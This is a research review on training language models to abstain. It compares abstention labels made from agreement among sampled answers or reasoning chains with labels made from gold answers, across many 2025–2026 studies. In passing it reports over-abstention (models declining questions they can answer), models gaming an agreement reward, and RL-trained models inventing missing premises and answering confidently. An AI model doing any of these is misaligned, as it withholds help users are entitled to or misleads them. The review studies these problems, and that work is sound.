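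The usual way to measure agreement in these models is self-consistency, which dates from 2022. It samples several chains for one question and takes the most common final answer. Under an abstention rule, the model then declines the question if too small a share of the chains gave that answer.

### One answer, several routes

Final answers to maths problems are mostly numbers, so comparing them rarely requires an entailment model. But comparing only the final answers leaves out the steps that led to them. Suppose the question is in which country the architect of a certain theatre was born. One chain names an architect from Milan, another names one from Turin, and a third names one from Rome. All three chains end with Italy, so the majority fraction is 1, although at most one of them has the right architect. Comparing the steps would reveal the model's uncertainty. Such coincidences are most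 likely for questions with few possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions.

Real models also reach answers that their own steps don't support. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, asked models questions that require several facts, first directly and then with a list of sub-questions. In 17.6% of the cases where GPT-5.1's two answers disagreed, the direct answer was right and the step-by-step one was wrong. In one example, a model gave the right final answer but could not produce the facts that lead to it. Under a rule that required the steps to agree, the model would decline such questions, which is over-abstention if only the answer matters.

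Reasoning chains that give the same wrong answer also tend to agree on the steps. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared pairs of chains on competition maths problems. On 94% of the problems, two chains were more likely to share a basic logical error if they gave the same wrong answer than if they gave different wrong answers. Comparing steps would therefore do little to expose a mistake that every chain makes.

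Agreement in reasoning can still change without a similar change in agreement on final answers. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) rewards a model during training when its chains reason alike. After this training, at least three of four chains gave the same final answer on 48.8% of problems, compared with 48.7% after ordinary training. On the remaining problems, a single chain was right 28.1% of the time, up from 21.2%. A rule of abstaining on all of these remaining problems would therefore discard more correct answers after the new training than after ordinary training.

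### Longer chains, fewer samples

Sampling reasoning chains takes far more compute than sampling short answers. If a chain takes 8,000 tokens, ten chains for each of 2,000 questions come to 160 million tokens, 400 times as many as 20-token answers would take. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, allowed up to 60,000 tokens per chain. They measured how well agreement and the models' stated confidence each separate right answers from wrong ones in three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROCs over 17 tasks.

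| Subject | Agreement, 2 chains | Agreement, 8 chains | Stated confidence, 1 chain | Both, 2 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.685 | 0.749 |

Two chains either agree or don't, so the AUROC in the first column depends only on how often they agree:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + P(\text{agree} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong})}{2}.$$

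A value of 0.706 means that two chains agree 41 percentage points more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

The last column averages the majority fraction with the mean confidence stated in the chains that gave the majority answer. With two chains, this average beat agreement among eight chains in every subject. A labeller could therefore get a better score from a quarter of the sampling, still without gold answers. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as both signals had some weight.

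The averages obscure one case in which agreement failed badly. On GSM8K, the grade-school maths set, its AUROC for Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.570 with two chains and only 0.597 with eight. Extra chains help when some of them reach a different answer, so this model probably repeats most of its few mistakes in nearly every chain.

Del and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b with brief and with extended reasoning, giving both the same total number of tokens. Agreement was a markedly weaker signal with extended reasoning. This may be partly because fewer long chains fit in the same number of tokens. They also suggest that the model may consider and discard several candidate answers within one long chain, so the chain already includes uncertainty that would otherwise show up as differences between samples.

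Results for models that reason about images are mixed. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), agreement predicted errors steadily better as Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct produced more chains on visual maths problems. But in *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), the entropy of a reasoning model's answers to simple yes-or-no questions about pictures predicted errors no better than guessing (AUROC 0.492). Entropy worked well on the version of the model that answers without reasoning, where declining the most uncertain 37% of questions raised accuracy from 87.4% to 96.7%.

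### What reinforcement learning does to agreement

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards chains that end in the right answer, which concentrates probability on fewer answers. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured this effect by sampling 32 chains per maths question before and after training. For ProRL, average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, a 24% fall in the error rate, while the entropy of the final answers fell by 49%, from 1.30 to 0.66. For DAPO-32B, the error rate fell by 32% and the entropy by 62%.

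These figures alone don't prove that the models' mistakes became more consistent. When a model is right more often, its chains should also agree more often, and the averages combine right and wrong answers. Wu and colleagues also counted unfinished chains as a separate answer, so some of the drop may come from more chains finishing.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on held-out problems mostly levels off after the first few passes through the training data, while further training keeps concentrating the model's probability on fewer responses. Agreement can then rise with little gain in accuracy. An agreement threshold chosen before reinforcement learning may therefore be too lenient afterwards, and a labeller should choose it again using the trained model.

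Comparing the steps may not avoid this problem, because *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that chains for the same question also become more alike in wording, logic and meaning. Uncertainty about individual tokens is not a substitute for comparing answers either, even though it takes less compute to measure. In ProRL and DAPO-32B, average next-token entropy rose while the entropy of the final answers fell.

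Some correct answers stop appearing after training. With at least 1,024 attempts per question, ProRL's starting model solved 163 questions that ProRL never solved, while ProRL solved 36 that the starting model did not. Most of the lost answers were probably too rare to appear among ten samples, so losing them matters less for abstention labels than the general rise in agreement.

### Four votes out of seven

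Madhwal and colleagues tested agreement directly as an abstention rule. They drew seven answers to each question and abstained unless at least four had the same meaning. GPT-5.1 used its medium reasoning setting for all seven. The table compares this rule with their own method, which abstains when the direct answer differs from the answer reached through sub-questions.

| Question set | Errors caught, four of seven | Abstentions that were errors | Errors caught, sub-questions | Abstentions that were errors |
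|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 18% | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| FRAMES | 12% | 91% | 52% | 66% |
| Mintaka | 15% | 43% | 32% | 68% |
| MuSiQue | 5% | 86% | 59% | 75% |

The four-vote rule let through at least 82% of GPT-5.1's errors on every set. One reason is that a wrong answer the model gives 70% of the time gets four or more of seven votes with probability 0.87. Requiring six votes lowers this probability to 0.33, and requiring all seven lowers it to 0.08. But requiring all seven would also reject a correct answer more than half the time, even if the model gives that answer 90% of the time.

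A second test suggests that the lenient threshold caused much of the voting rule's poor performance. Madhwal and colleagues tried every threshold from one to seven votes on three question sets and four other models, and six or seven votes always worked best. With these stricter thresholds, voting caught 68% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, compared with an average of 26% on the same sets under the four-vote rule. The sub-question method caught 55%, though it still caught more errors than voting in the three smaller models. They chose the best thresholds on the test questions themselves, which makes the voting rule look better than it is. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) offers a more careful way to choose a threshold for a pool of chains, with a guarantee on how often the model answers confidently and wrongly.

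Changing the form of the question exposes some errors that repeating it does not, because an answer that is stable under one prompt may change under another. This method needs sub-questions, and people verified every set in the main tests. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote them instead, 103 of the 120 that the researchers checked were usable. Some wrong answers were also consistent across both forms of the question. On CRAG, another question set, GPT-5.1 did better when the rule also required abstaining if the model answered no to "Are you sure?".

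### Questions with no answer

Agreement is a poor test when the question itself is flawed. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives an example that asks for $x^2 + y$, where $x$ is a positive number satisfying $\cos(\arctan x) = x$ and $y is never defined. The equation gives $x^2 = (\sqrt5 - 1)/2$, or about 0.618. If every chain ignores $y$, they all answer 0.618, the majority fraction is 1, and the rule does not abstain. It correctly abstains only if the chains handle the missing $y$ differently enough for their answers to scatter, for example by each inventing a different value.

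Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested such questions on a large scale. They took questions about images and documents and made about half of them unanswerable, for example by masking part of a picture or removing a page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each question ten times, and the rule abstained when no answer had a majority. It abstained on only 17.3% of the unanswerable image questions. If the model had picked at random between two answers, they would have tied 5–5 on about 25% of the questions, and the rule would have abstained on those. So the samples must usually have agreed on the same unsupported answer.

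The paper reports a correlation of −0.109 for this rule, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The measure also penalises wrong answers to answerable questions, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean that the model abstained on the wrong questions. The published figures imply that the rule abstained on roughly 12% of the answerable questions, slightly less than on the unanswerable ones. A correlation based only on whether it abstained on the right questions would be about +0.07, which is very weak but positive.

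On the document questions, the rule abstained on 69.2% of the unanswerable ones but correctly answered only 41.4% of the answerable ones, down from 66.7% when the model never abstained. Its correlation was 0.083. Prompting the model to first reason about whether the evidence was available and then answer once worked better on both sets, with correlations of 0.334 and 0.284. The model could often detect that evidence was missing when asked to look for it, but repeating the question did not reveal this ability.

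*AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers 20 datasets, similarly found that reasoning chains often expressed uncertainty and then ended in a confident answer. A rule that compares only final answers ignores that evidence. A judge that also read the chains recognised more of the cases where the model should abstain, but also raised more false alarms.

It is less clear whether training for reasoning makes models worse at declining. *AbstentionBench* reports a 24% average drop in abstention, though *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that the average covers only two pairs of models. Liang and colleagues cite *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) as evidence that models trained by reinforcement learning may invent missing conditions and answer confidently. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1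 abstains far less than DeepSeek-V3, with only modest accuracy on the extra questions it attempts. These results are what one would expect if training sometimes rewards guessing but never rewards abstaining.

Later results are less uniform. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ordinary maths training and tested it on *AbstentionBench*. When the prompt invited abstention, the share of questions the model declined, among those it should have declined, fell from 59.5% before training to 49.9% after. Without that invitation, the share rose from 38.7% to 45.2%. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), even a reward for accuracy alone improved abstention on questions with missing information. Those models could already reason before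 this training, so the result doesn't contradict the comparison with models that don't reason.

### Chain agreement as a training signal

Researchers have used agreement among chains mostly to teach models to solve problems. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) did this for maths and logic without gold answers. Later methods reward each chain that reaches the majority answer, and several of them avoid training on weak majorities. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) ignores a question if no two chains agree. *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that majority answers are much less accurate when few chains support them, so it weights each candidate answer by the number of chains that reach it instead of using only the most common one.

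*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) comes closest to the labelling procedure for short answers. It scores each question from 0 to 1 by dividing the entropy of the final answers by the logarithm of the number of chains. Ten chains that split 7–2–1 score 0.80/2.30, or 0.35. If the score is below a threshold, the method keeps the shortest chain that reaches the majority answer as a worked example; otherwise it discards the question.

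To teach abstention, a labeller would have to turn the discarded questions into "I don't know" examples. Reasoning makes this harder in two ways. First, each example needs a chain as well as a reply. A bare refusal might teach the model to give up without thinking, and the sampled chains all lead to particular answers, so a person or a model would have to write a chain that ends in "I don't know". Second, scattered answers to a maths problem often mean that the problem is hard but the model can still solve it. After the training that rewards similar reasoning, at least one of four chains was right on 52.4% of the problems without a strong majority. Labelling these problems "I don't know" would discourage the model from attempting them.

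*CalibraRL* (2026) uses a group of sampled replies to estimate the reward for abstaining during reinforcement learning, rather than relying on fixed targets. It was built for models that answer from retrieved documents. Increasing the group from 4 replies to 32 raised precision by 10.6 percentage points on Natural Questions, 5.1 on TriviaQA and 4.7 on HotpotQA, but increasing it to 64 added little. Groups of 32 would take a lot of compute if every reply contained a long chain.

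Li and colleagues use agreement to judge reasoning chains. A much larger model compares two chains for the same problem eight times, and the pair enters the training data only if at least five verdicts match. This kept 85% of about 91,000 pairs. The smaller model is then trained to make the same comparisons before its maths training. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the maths average by 2.2 points and the abstention score by 5.6 compared with ordinary training. The agreement is among verdicts from the larger model, which is given the correct answer, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn abstention from agreement among its own chains.

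*Abstain-R1* offers an alternative to agreement for questions with missing premises. About 30% of its reinforcement learning questions are unanswerable. On these, the reward is 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and 1 if the model also identifies what is missing. On answerable questions, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for abstaining. The method uses gold answers for the answerable questions, but a labeller can make an unanswerable one without knowing the solution, by deleting a necessary condition from an ordinary problem. Adding such questions to a set labelled by agreement would cover a kind of error that more sampling may never reveal.

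## Are these labels as good as labels made from gold answers?

In experiments where models differ mainly in the source of their labels, those trained on agreement labels sometimes do better than those trained on gold labels. In theory, gold labels should be better. In the earlier invented set of 1,000 questions, the model gives 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones before any abstention training, so its accuracy-engagement distance is 0.40 (lower is better). Learning the agreement labels perfectly would reduce the distance to 0.37, while learning the gold labels perfectly would reduce it to 0.28.

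### Trivia relations and exam questions

Zhang and colleagues' R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U allow an early comparison of the two kinds of label. R-Tuning labels a question "unsure" if the model got it wrong, while R-Tuning-U gives that label to the half of the questions with the most scattered answers. Both methods keep the gold answer in every training target, so only the "unsure" labels differ.

They scored the models by average precision, which ranks a model's answers from most to least confident. At each correct answer, it takes the share of answers up to that point that are correct, and then it averages those shares. Suppose a model gives three answers, two of them right. If the wrong one ranks last, average precision is 1. If it ranks in the middle, the score is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83, and if it ranks first, 0.58. A random ranking scores about the same as the model's accuracy, so a higher score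 can come from more correct answers as well as from better confidence estimates.

Entropy labels gave higher scores than gold labels in all six ParaRel comparisons, which covered three models on familiar and unfamiliar topics, though one difference was only 0.1. On ParaRel topics absent from training, LLaMA-13B scored 80.9 with entropy labels and 77.3 with gold labels. On MMLU, gold labels gave higher scores in three of the four comparisons with the two larger models. On unfamiliar MMLU subjects, LLaMA-13B scored 77.4 with gold labels and 72.7 with entropy labels. The smallest model scored about 25 on MMLU with either kind of label, which is what guessing among four options would give.

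MMLU's four answer options may also explain why entropy did worse on it. Two random guesses match a quarter of the time, and a model that tends to pick one letter looks consistent even on questions it cannot answer.

### Full sentences and short answers

Tjandra and colleagues removed the gold answers from the targets, so their comparison is closer to one between having an answer key and having none. The table gives average accuracy-engagement distances for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The semantic-entropy column uses labels from the larger of their two judges, Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

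| Answers and test questions | Semantic entropy | Gold labels | String entropy | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, familiar datasets | 0.364 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.380 |
| Sentences, unfamiliar datasets | 0.406 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.425 |
| Short, familiar datasets | 0.428 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.467 |
| Short, unfamiliar datasets | 0.473 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.525 |

The paper's headline figure for sentence answers is a reduction of up to 30.1% in "hallucination rates". This is a reduction in the distance, not in the number of wrong answers, and the baseline is string entropy, which does badly on sentences. Compared with gold labels, the reduction is about 9%. The headline figure for short answers, 8.7%, uses gold labels as the baseline.

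Surprisingly, training on gold labels left the model slightly worse than no training at all in three of the four settings. Training on semantic-entropy labels brought only a small improvement. If the untrained model answers every question, its distance equals its error rate, and declining exactly the questions it gets wrong would divide that distance by $\sqrt2$. For sentence answers on familiar datasets, this would lower the distance from 0.380 to 0.269. Semantic-entropy labels achieved about 14% of that reduction, and about 28% of the corresponding reduction for short answers.

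The experiment favoured semantic entropy because the 70B model judged whether sampled answers matched each other, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct judged whether answers matched the gold answer. When DeBERTa made the semantic-entropy labels, sentence answers on familiar datasets scored 0.411, worse than with gold labels. A fair test would use the same judge for both kinds of label. The larger judge doesn't explain the short-answer results, though, because DeBERTa's labels also beat the gold ones there.

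The other advantage was the choice among nine thresholds. It matters because of how the distance weighs mistakes against abstentions. With $I$ wrong answers and $C$ right ones out of $D$ questions, declining one more question lowers the expected distance only if the chance $p$ of answering it correctly satisfies roughly

$$p < \frac{I}{I + D - C}.$$

For a model that answers everything, the limit is one half. In the invented example, a model that has learned the agreement labels gives 150 wrong answers and 500 right ones, which lowers the limit to 150/650, or 0.23. So the measure penalizes guessing less as the model abstains more. R-Tuning's fixed rule can't adapt to this the way a threshold sweep can.

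Tjandra and colleagues also had to train with limited compute, and their models could not fit the training labels exactly. The ranking might change with more training.

### A different training set matters more than a different label

An and Xu used more data (15,000 ParaRel questions) and found a different pattern. Their 0-to-100 score is the harmonic mean of an F1 score for answering and an F1 score for abstaining, so it is low if either is low.

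| Test set | Llama-3-8B, gold | Llama-3-8B, semantic entropy | Qwen2.5-7B, gold | Qwen2.5-7B, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (training set) | 79.0 | 76.6 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| TriviaQA | 49.5 | 47.7 | 54.4 | 45.4 |
| Natural Questions | 43.5 | 40.0 | 38.7 | 47.2 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 39.5 | 31.0 | 48.3 | 54.0 |

Gold labels won six of the eight comparisons. But the score favours them because it counts a test question as known if the original model answered it correctly, which is the same rule used to make the gold labels. The accuracy-engagement distance does not favour one kind of label in this way.

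All the scores fall steeply outside ParaRel, and the source of the labels explains little of the drop. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on gold labels by R-Tuning, but used questions from TriviaQA. Their model scored 74.4 on TriviaQA, 58.7 on Natural Questions and 63.5 on SciQ, compared with 49.5, 43.5 and 39.5 after training on ParaRel. The two teams checked answers differently and used different amounts of data, so the choice of training questions doesn't account for the whole gap. But the gap is far larger than most of the differences between gold and agreement labels. Someone with many realistic questions but no answers may do better to label them by agreement than to use gold labels from a dataset very different from what users ask.

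### No detected difference is not equality

In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) scored the model's single most likely answer, without sampling, by the average log-probability of its tokens. They replaced the lowest-scoring answers with "I'm not sure." The score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86. Labels made this way need no gold answers, but they measure the model's confidence in one wording rather than agreement among several answers. Like agreement, the score misses mistakes the model makes confidently.

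They trained six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 700 questions, once with these labels and once with gold labels. They then adjusted the threshold so that both versions of each model would answer about the same number of questions, and compared error rates on the questions each version answered.

| Model | Untrained error rate | Gold labels | Probability labels | Coverage with probability labels |
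|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71% | 40% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59% | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 15% | 16% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 76% | 32% | 29% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66% | 22% | 19% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 21% | 18% | 19% |

The 95% confidence intervals overlapped for every model, which Asaria and colleagues rightly describe as a failure to detect a difference. Qwen3-1.7B answered only 8% of the 700 test questions, or about 56, and got about 16 of those wrong. The true error rate of its answers could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 40%, so the test could miss even a large difference between the labels. To show that the labels are equally good, researchers would have to choose a margin in advance, such as three percentage points, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference fits inside it. They would also have to repeat the training, because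 one run per model cannot show how much the results vary.

Coverage was also not closely matched. The gold-labelled models answered roughly 15% to 50% of questions, so the two Qwen models that answered 8% and 9% with probability labels must have answered far fewer than their gold-labelled counterparts. A model that answers fewer questions can have a lower error rate because it answers only the easy ones, even if it is no better at identifying which questions it can answer correctly.

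### Half a million questions with both labels

The cleanest comparison comes from Ni and colleagues, who trained the same network to predict confidence on the same 567,647 questions with each kind of label. One label was the share of 20 samples that agreed with the model's most likely answer, and the other was the share that were correct. The table gives the AUROC for telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's right answers from its wrong ones.

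| Test set | Agreement labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Natural Questions | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| HotpotQA | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| ParaRel | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Average, weighted by size | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Agreement is a good substitute for gold answers on TriviaQA, where researchers have tested these methods most often. It is barely better than guessing on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require several facts. Many of those questions ask the model to compare two people or films, which leaves only two likely answers, so a model can easily give the same wrong answer every time.

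More sampling wouldn't help, because agreement labels computed from two samples trained the model almost as well as labels from twenty, with an average AUROC of 0.71 in both cases. The important errors are systematic. On 2WikiMultihopQA, agreement measured directly with 20 samples had an AUROC of only 0.55, and the trained model closely reproduced that agreement.

R-Tuning-U's targets contained gold answers, so its average precision partly reflects facts it learned in training. This may explain why it leads on ParaRel despite the weak result on the same dataset.

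These figures come from ranking answers by confidence, and nobody has repeated the experiment with models that learn to say "I don't know". Still, a difference of 0.15 in AUROC is large, and it casts doubt on whether agreement labels are generally as good as gold ones.

### Why gold labels are noisy too

Gold labels identify errors much better, but they did badly for Tjandra and colleagues. One reason is that a single gold verdict is a poor measure of what a model knows.

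A model can guess correctly. If it gets a question right 30% of the time and the labeller checks one answer sampled at temperature 1, the question has a 30% chance of being labelled "answer". If the labeller checks ten samples and requires at least six to be right, the chance falls to about 5%. On four-option multiple-choice exams, a model that knows nothing about a subject gets about a quarter of the questions right. Taking more samples can't correct for these lucky guesses if the model picks the same letter each time.

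The opposite error happens when the answer key omits a correct answer. In An and Xu's version of the fruit juice question, the stored answer is "maid", so an exact match would mark "Minute Maid" wrong and train the model to decline a question it answers correctly. They avoid this by accepting an answer if it contains the stored answer or the stored answer contains it, but that rule would also accept "Old Maid". Asaria and colleagues made their gold labels by matching text against the listed answers and their aliases, but used a language model to judge answers in the final test. They suggest gold labels made by such a judge as a stronger baseline.

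Answer keys also go out of date. TriviaQA is from 2017, so its answer to a question about a current record holder may now be wrong. If it is, a newer model that correctly names today's holder would be marked wrong and learn to say "I don't know" instead.

Even a label that correctly judges the model's most likely answer doesn't measure how certain the model is. An answer the model gives 95% of the time can get the same label as one it gives only slightly more often than another. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that correctness only approximates knowledge. It relies on the hypothesis that a model that gets a general trivia question wrong is more likely to be making something up than to have learned a falsehood. If that were always true, gold and agreement labels would rarely conflict over wrong answers.

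When the gold label conflicts with the label from agreement, the gold label can be correct but hard to learn. If every sample names Sydney as Australia's capital, the samples show much the same agreement as when every sample correctly names Paris as France's, yet the two questions have opposite gold labels. The model must either memorise the exception or become more cautious about all capitals. An and colleagues argue that such contradictions blur the boundary a model learns between answering and refusing, causing both false answers and needless refusals.

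### Gold labels from many answers

The obvious remedy for lucky guesses is to grade several answers to each question. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and tried different ways of using the share that were correct. Their simplest rule treats a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is correct. This is lenient, since a question the model gets right only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of counting as known.

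Another of their methods turns every sample into a separate training example. If seven of the ten answers to the juice question are right, the model trains on those seven and on three apologies for not being able to answer. At temperature 0, a model that learned these proportions would answer roughly when its estimated chance of being right is above half.

Tjandra and colleagues note that Cheng and others (2024) also sampled several answers and taught models to abstain when too few were correct. But in their comparisons, Zhang, Tjandra, An and Xu, and Asaria all based each gold label on a single answer, so they compared agreement labels only with the weakest kind of gold label. Ni and colleagues, who graded 20 answers per question, found the largest advantage for gold labels.

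### Leaving out the borderline questions

An and colleagues propose removing the questions whose labels are least reliable. They trained a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict, from a hidden state, whether the model would answer correctly. The further a question's hidden state lies from the probe's dividing line, the more confident the prediction. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on equal-sized groups of other questions, chosen by that distance.

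| Training questions | Score on TriviaQA | Score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest quarter | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 |

The scores use An and Xu's 0-to-100 measure. Borderline questions clearly made worse training data, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of noise in gold labels. The probe, rather than the answer key, determined which questions got the target "I don't know", and its AUROC was below 0.6 near the dividing line. The quarter of questions nearest the line therefore had bad labels partly because the probe's performance there was close to chance.

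A simpler variant in the same paper avoids that problem. It samples ten answers per question and keeps only questions on which all ten are right or all ten are wrong. This raised the TriviaQA score from 75.0 with ordinary R-Tuning to 76.2, and the Natural Questions score from 58.7 to 60.0. The gains are small, and the filter also removes questions like the juice question, which the model usually gets right. A labeller without gold answers could similarly drop questions with middling entropy, but this would keep questions on which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

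Discarding too many questions also hurts performance. With the probe, keeping the furthest 25% of questions worked best, and keeping only 6.25% lowered the TriviaQA score to 68.1, probably because too few examples remained.

### Right answers lost to caution

Both kinds of label can cause over-abstention. Yang and colleagues measured it directly in Llama-2-Chat-13B after training on 8,000 TriviaQA questions with gold labels. On other TriviaQA questions, the model trained with their lenient rule declined 10% of those it had originally got right. A second method, which made a training example from every sample, raised this to 16%, but the model also declined 68% of the questions it could not answer, compared with 48% under the lenient rule. On unambiguous Google queries, the second method's over-abstention rose to 24%.

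The losses in An and Xu's experiment were much larger. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 68.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly before training on ParaRel, but only 26.3% after training with gold labels and 24.0% with semantic-entropy labels. On ParaRel itself, the drop was much smaller, from 48.8% to 40.5% with gold labels and 45.9% with semantic-entropy labels. Over-abstention thus seems to depend more on how unfamiliar the test questions are than on where the labels came from.

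The error rates in Asaria and colleagues' experiment also came with a large loss of correct answers. Assuming that the untrained models answered everything, training on the probability labels reduced their correct answers by between 43% and 78%. The paper reports about seven useful abstentions for every wasted one, but at the coverage in the table the ratio would be between 1.6 and 4, so the reported ratio probably comes from a looser threshold.

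Part of any difference in over-abstention may come from the share of training examples that have "I don't know" as the target. An and colleagues varied this share while keeping the total at 20,000 questions. When more examples had answers as targets, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. R-Tuning-U always labels half its questions "unsure", while the share under R-Tuning depends on the model's accuracy, so changing the label source usually changes the share too. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to hold the number of "I don't know" examples constant and change only which questions receive them.

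### Where gold answers come back in

Many methods that label questions without gold answers use them at another step.

| Step | Use of gold answers |
|---|---|
| Writing the targets | R-Tuning-U keeps the gold answer in every target |
| Choosing the threshold | Tjandra and colleagues score nine models on 500 questions; Asaria and colleagues match the coverage of a model trained on gold labels |
| Rewarding answers | An and Xu add a reward for correct answers to stop the model from gaming the agreement reward |
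| Comparing meanings | Hoche and colleagues train their embedding model on answers marked right or wrong; Raveendran and colleagues tune their clustering rules for AUROC |
| Turning a score into a decision | Ni and colleagues choose a cut-off on a fifth of each test set |

The labels also depend, less visibly, on how the questions were chosen. These experiments use datasets designed so that each question would have a checkable answer. Unfiltered questions from users would include more that are ambiguous, unanswerable or open to several right answers, and agreement works poorly on those.

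Using a small number of gold answers still avoids the expense of labelling every training question. Ni and colleagues needed only about 1,000 after first training on agreement labels, and reached an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 when they trained on the same 1,000 without that first stage. On MMLU, whose multiple-choice format did not appear in training, starting with agreement labels gave better results than using gold labels alone, even when every training question had a gold label.

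## Is training better than checking agreement each time a question is asked?

Developers can also use agreement without training the model. Whenever someone asks a question, software draws ten sample answers from the model. If the samples agree well enough, the software shows the model's standard answer, and otherwise it replies "I don't know". This check measures agreement on the question being asked, while a trained model has to generalise from its training questions. Whoever runs the check can change the agreement threshold at any time, but the model has to generate about ten extra answers for every question.

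### A trained model against ten votes

Zhang and colleagues compared a version of this check with R-Tuning-U, which adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to each gold answer in the training data. For the check, they fine-tuned a second copy of each model on the gold answers alone, had it answer every test question ten times, and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as its confidence. On ParaRel topics absent from training, LLaMA-13B had an average precision of 80.9 with R-Tuning-U and 69.1 with the agreement check. R-Tuning-U scored higher in all 12 comparisons, which covered three models on familiar and unfamiliar parts of ParaRel and MMLU.

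The result surprised the researchers, because measuring uncertainty on the test question itself should be more accurate than predicting it. But the two copies learned from different targets, and on the unfamiliar ParaRel topics, R-Tuning-U got 48.4% of its answers right while the vote got 40.8%. Better answers raise average precision even if the confidence scores are no better. For the two smaller models, the copies' accuracy differed by less than one point, and R-Tuning-U's lead in average precision was 4.3 and 6.4 points, compared with 11.8 for the larger model.

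The same paper also compared the two ways of ranking on the same answers. The researchers took the majority answers from the vote and ranked them by the probability the R-Tuning-U model gave to "I am sure" coming next. For LLaMA-13B on unfamiliar ParaRel topics, average precision was 69.1 when the answers were ranked by votes and 50.5 when they were ranked by this probability. The votes gave the better ranking in 10 of the 12 comparisons. R-Tuning-U's lead must therefore come from something other than ranking the same answers better. Its answers were better, its confidence may be more accurate for its own answers than for another model's, and its full confidence score also included the probability of the answer.

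The answer-only copies beat ten votes in eight of the 12 comparisons when they gave one answer per question and ranked those answers by probability. LLaMA-7B reached 78.1 this way on unfamiliar ParaRel topics, above R-Tuning-U's 76.4. Ten votes allow at most ten levels of confidence, so many right and wrong answers tie. The experiment also never drew votes from the original model, before fine-tuning, as a developer who skips training would.

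### Better refusals or better answers?

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* makes that comparison by applying semantic entropy, computed from ten samples at temperature 1, to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters before any abstention training. The threshold is set so that each model answers exactly as many questions as its trained version. The table gives the error rate on answered questions, averaged over TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA (questions about entities). UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the advantage of abstaining during training, and TruthRL in this comparison gives abstentions a reward of zero.

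| Trained method | Trained model | Original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy training, then semantic entropy | Accuracy training, then probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Checking the original model produced fewer errors than R-Tuning or UCPO but more than TruthRL. To explain TruthRL's advantage, the paper splits the error rate into parts. If a model answers a share $c$ of the questions, its error rate on them is

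$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

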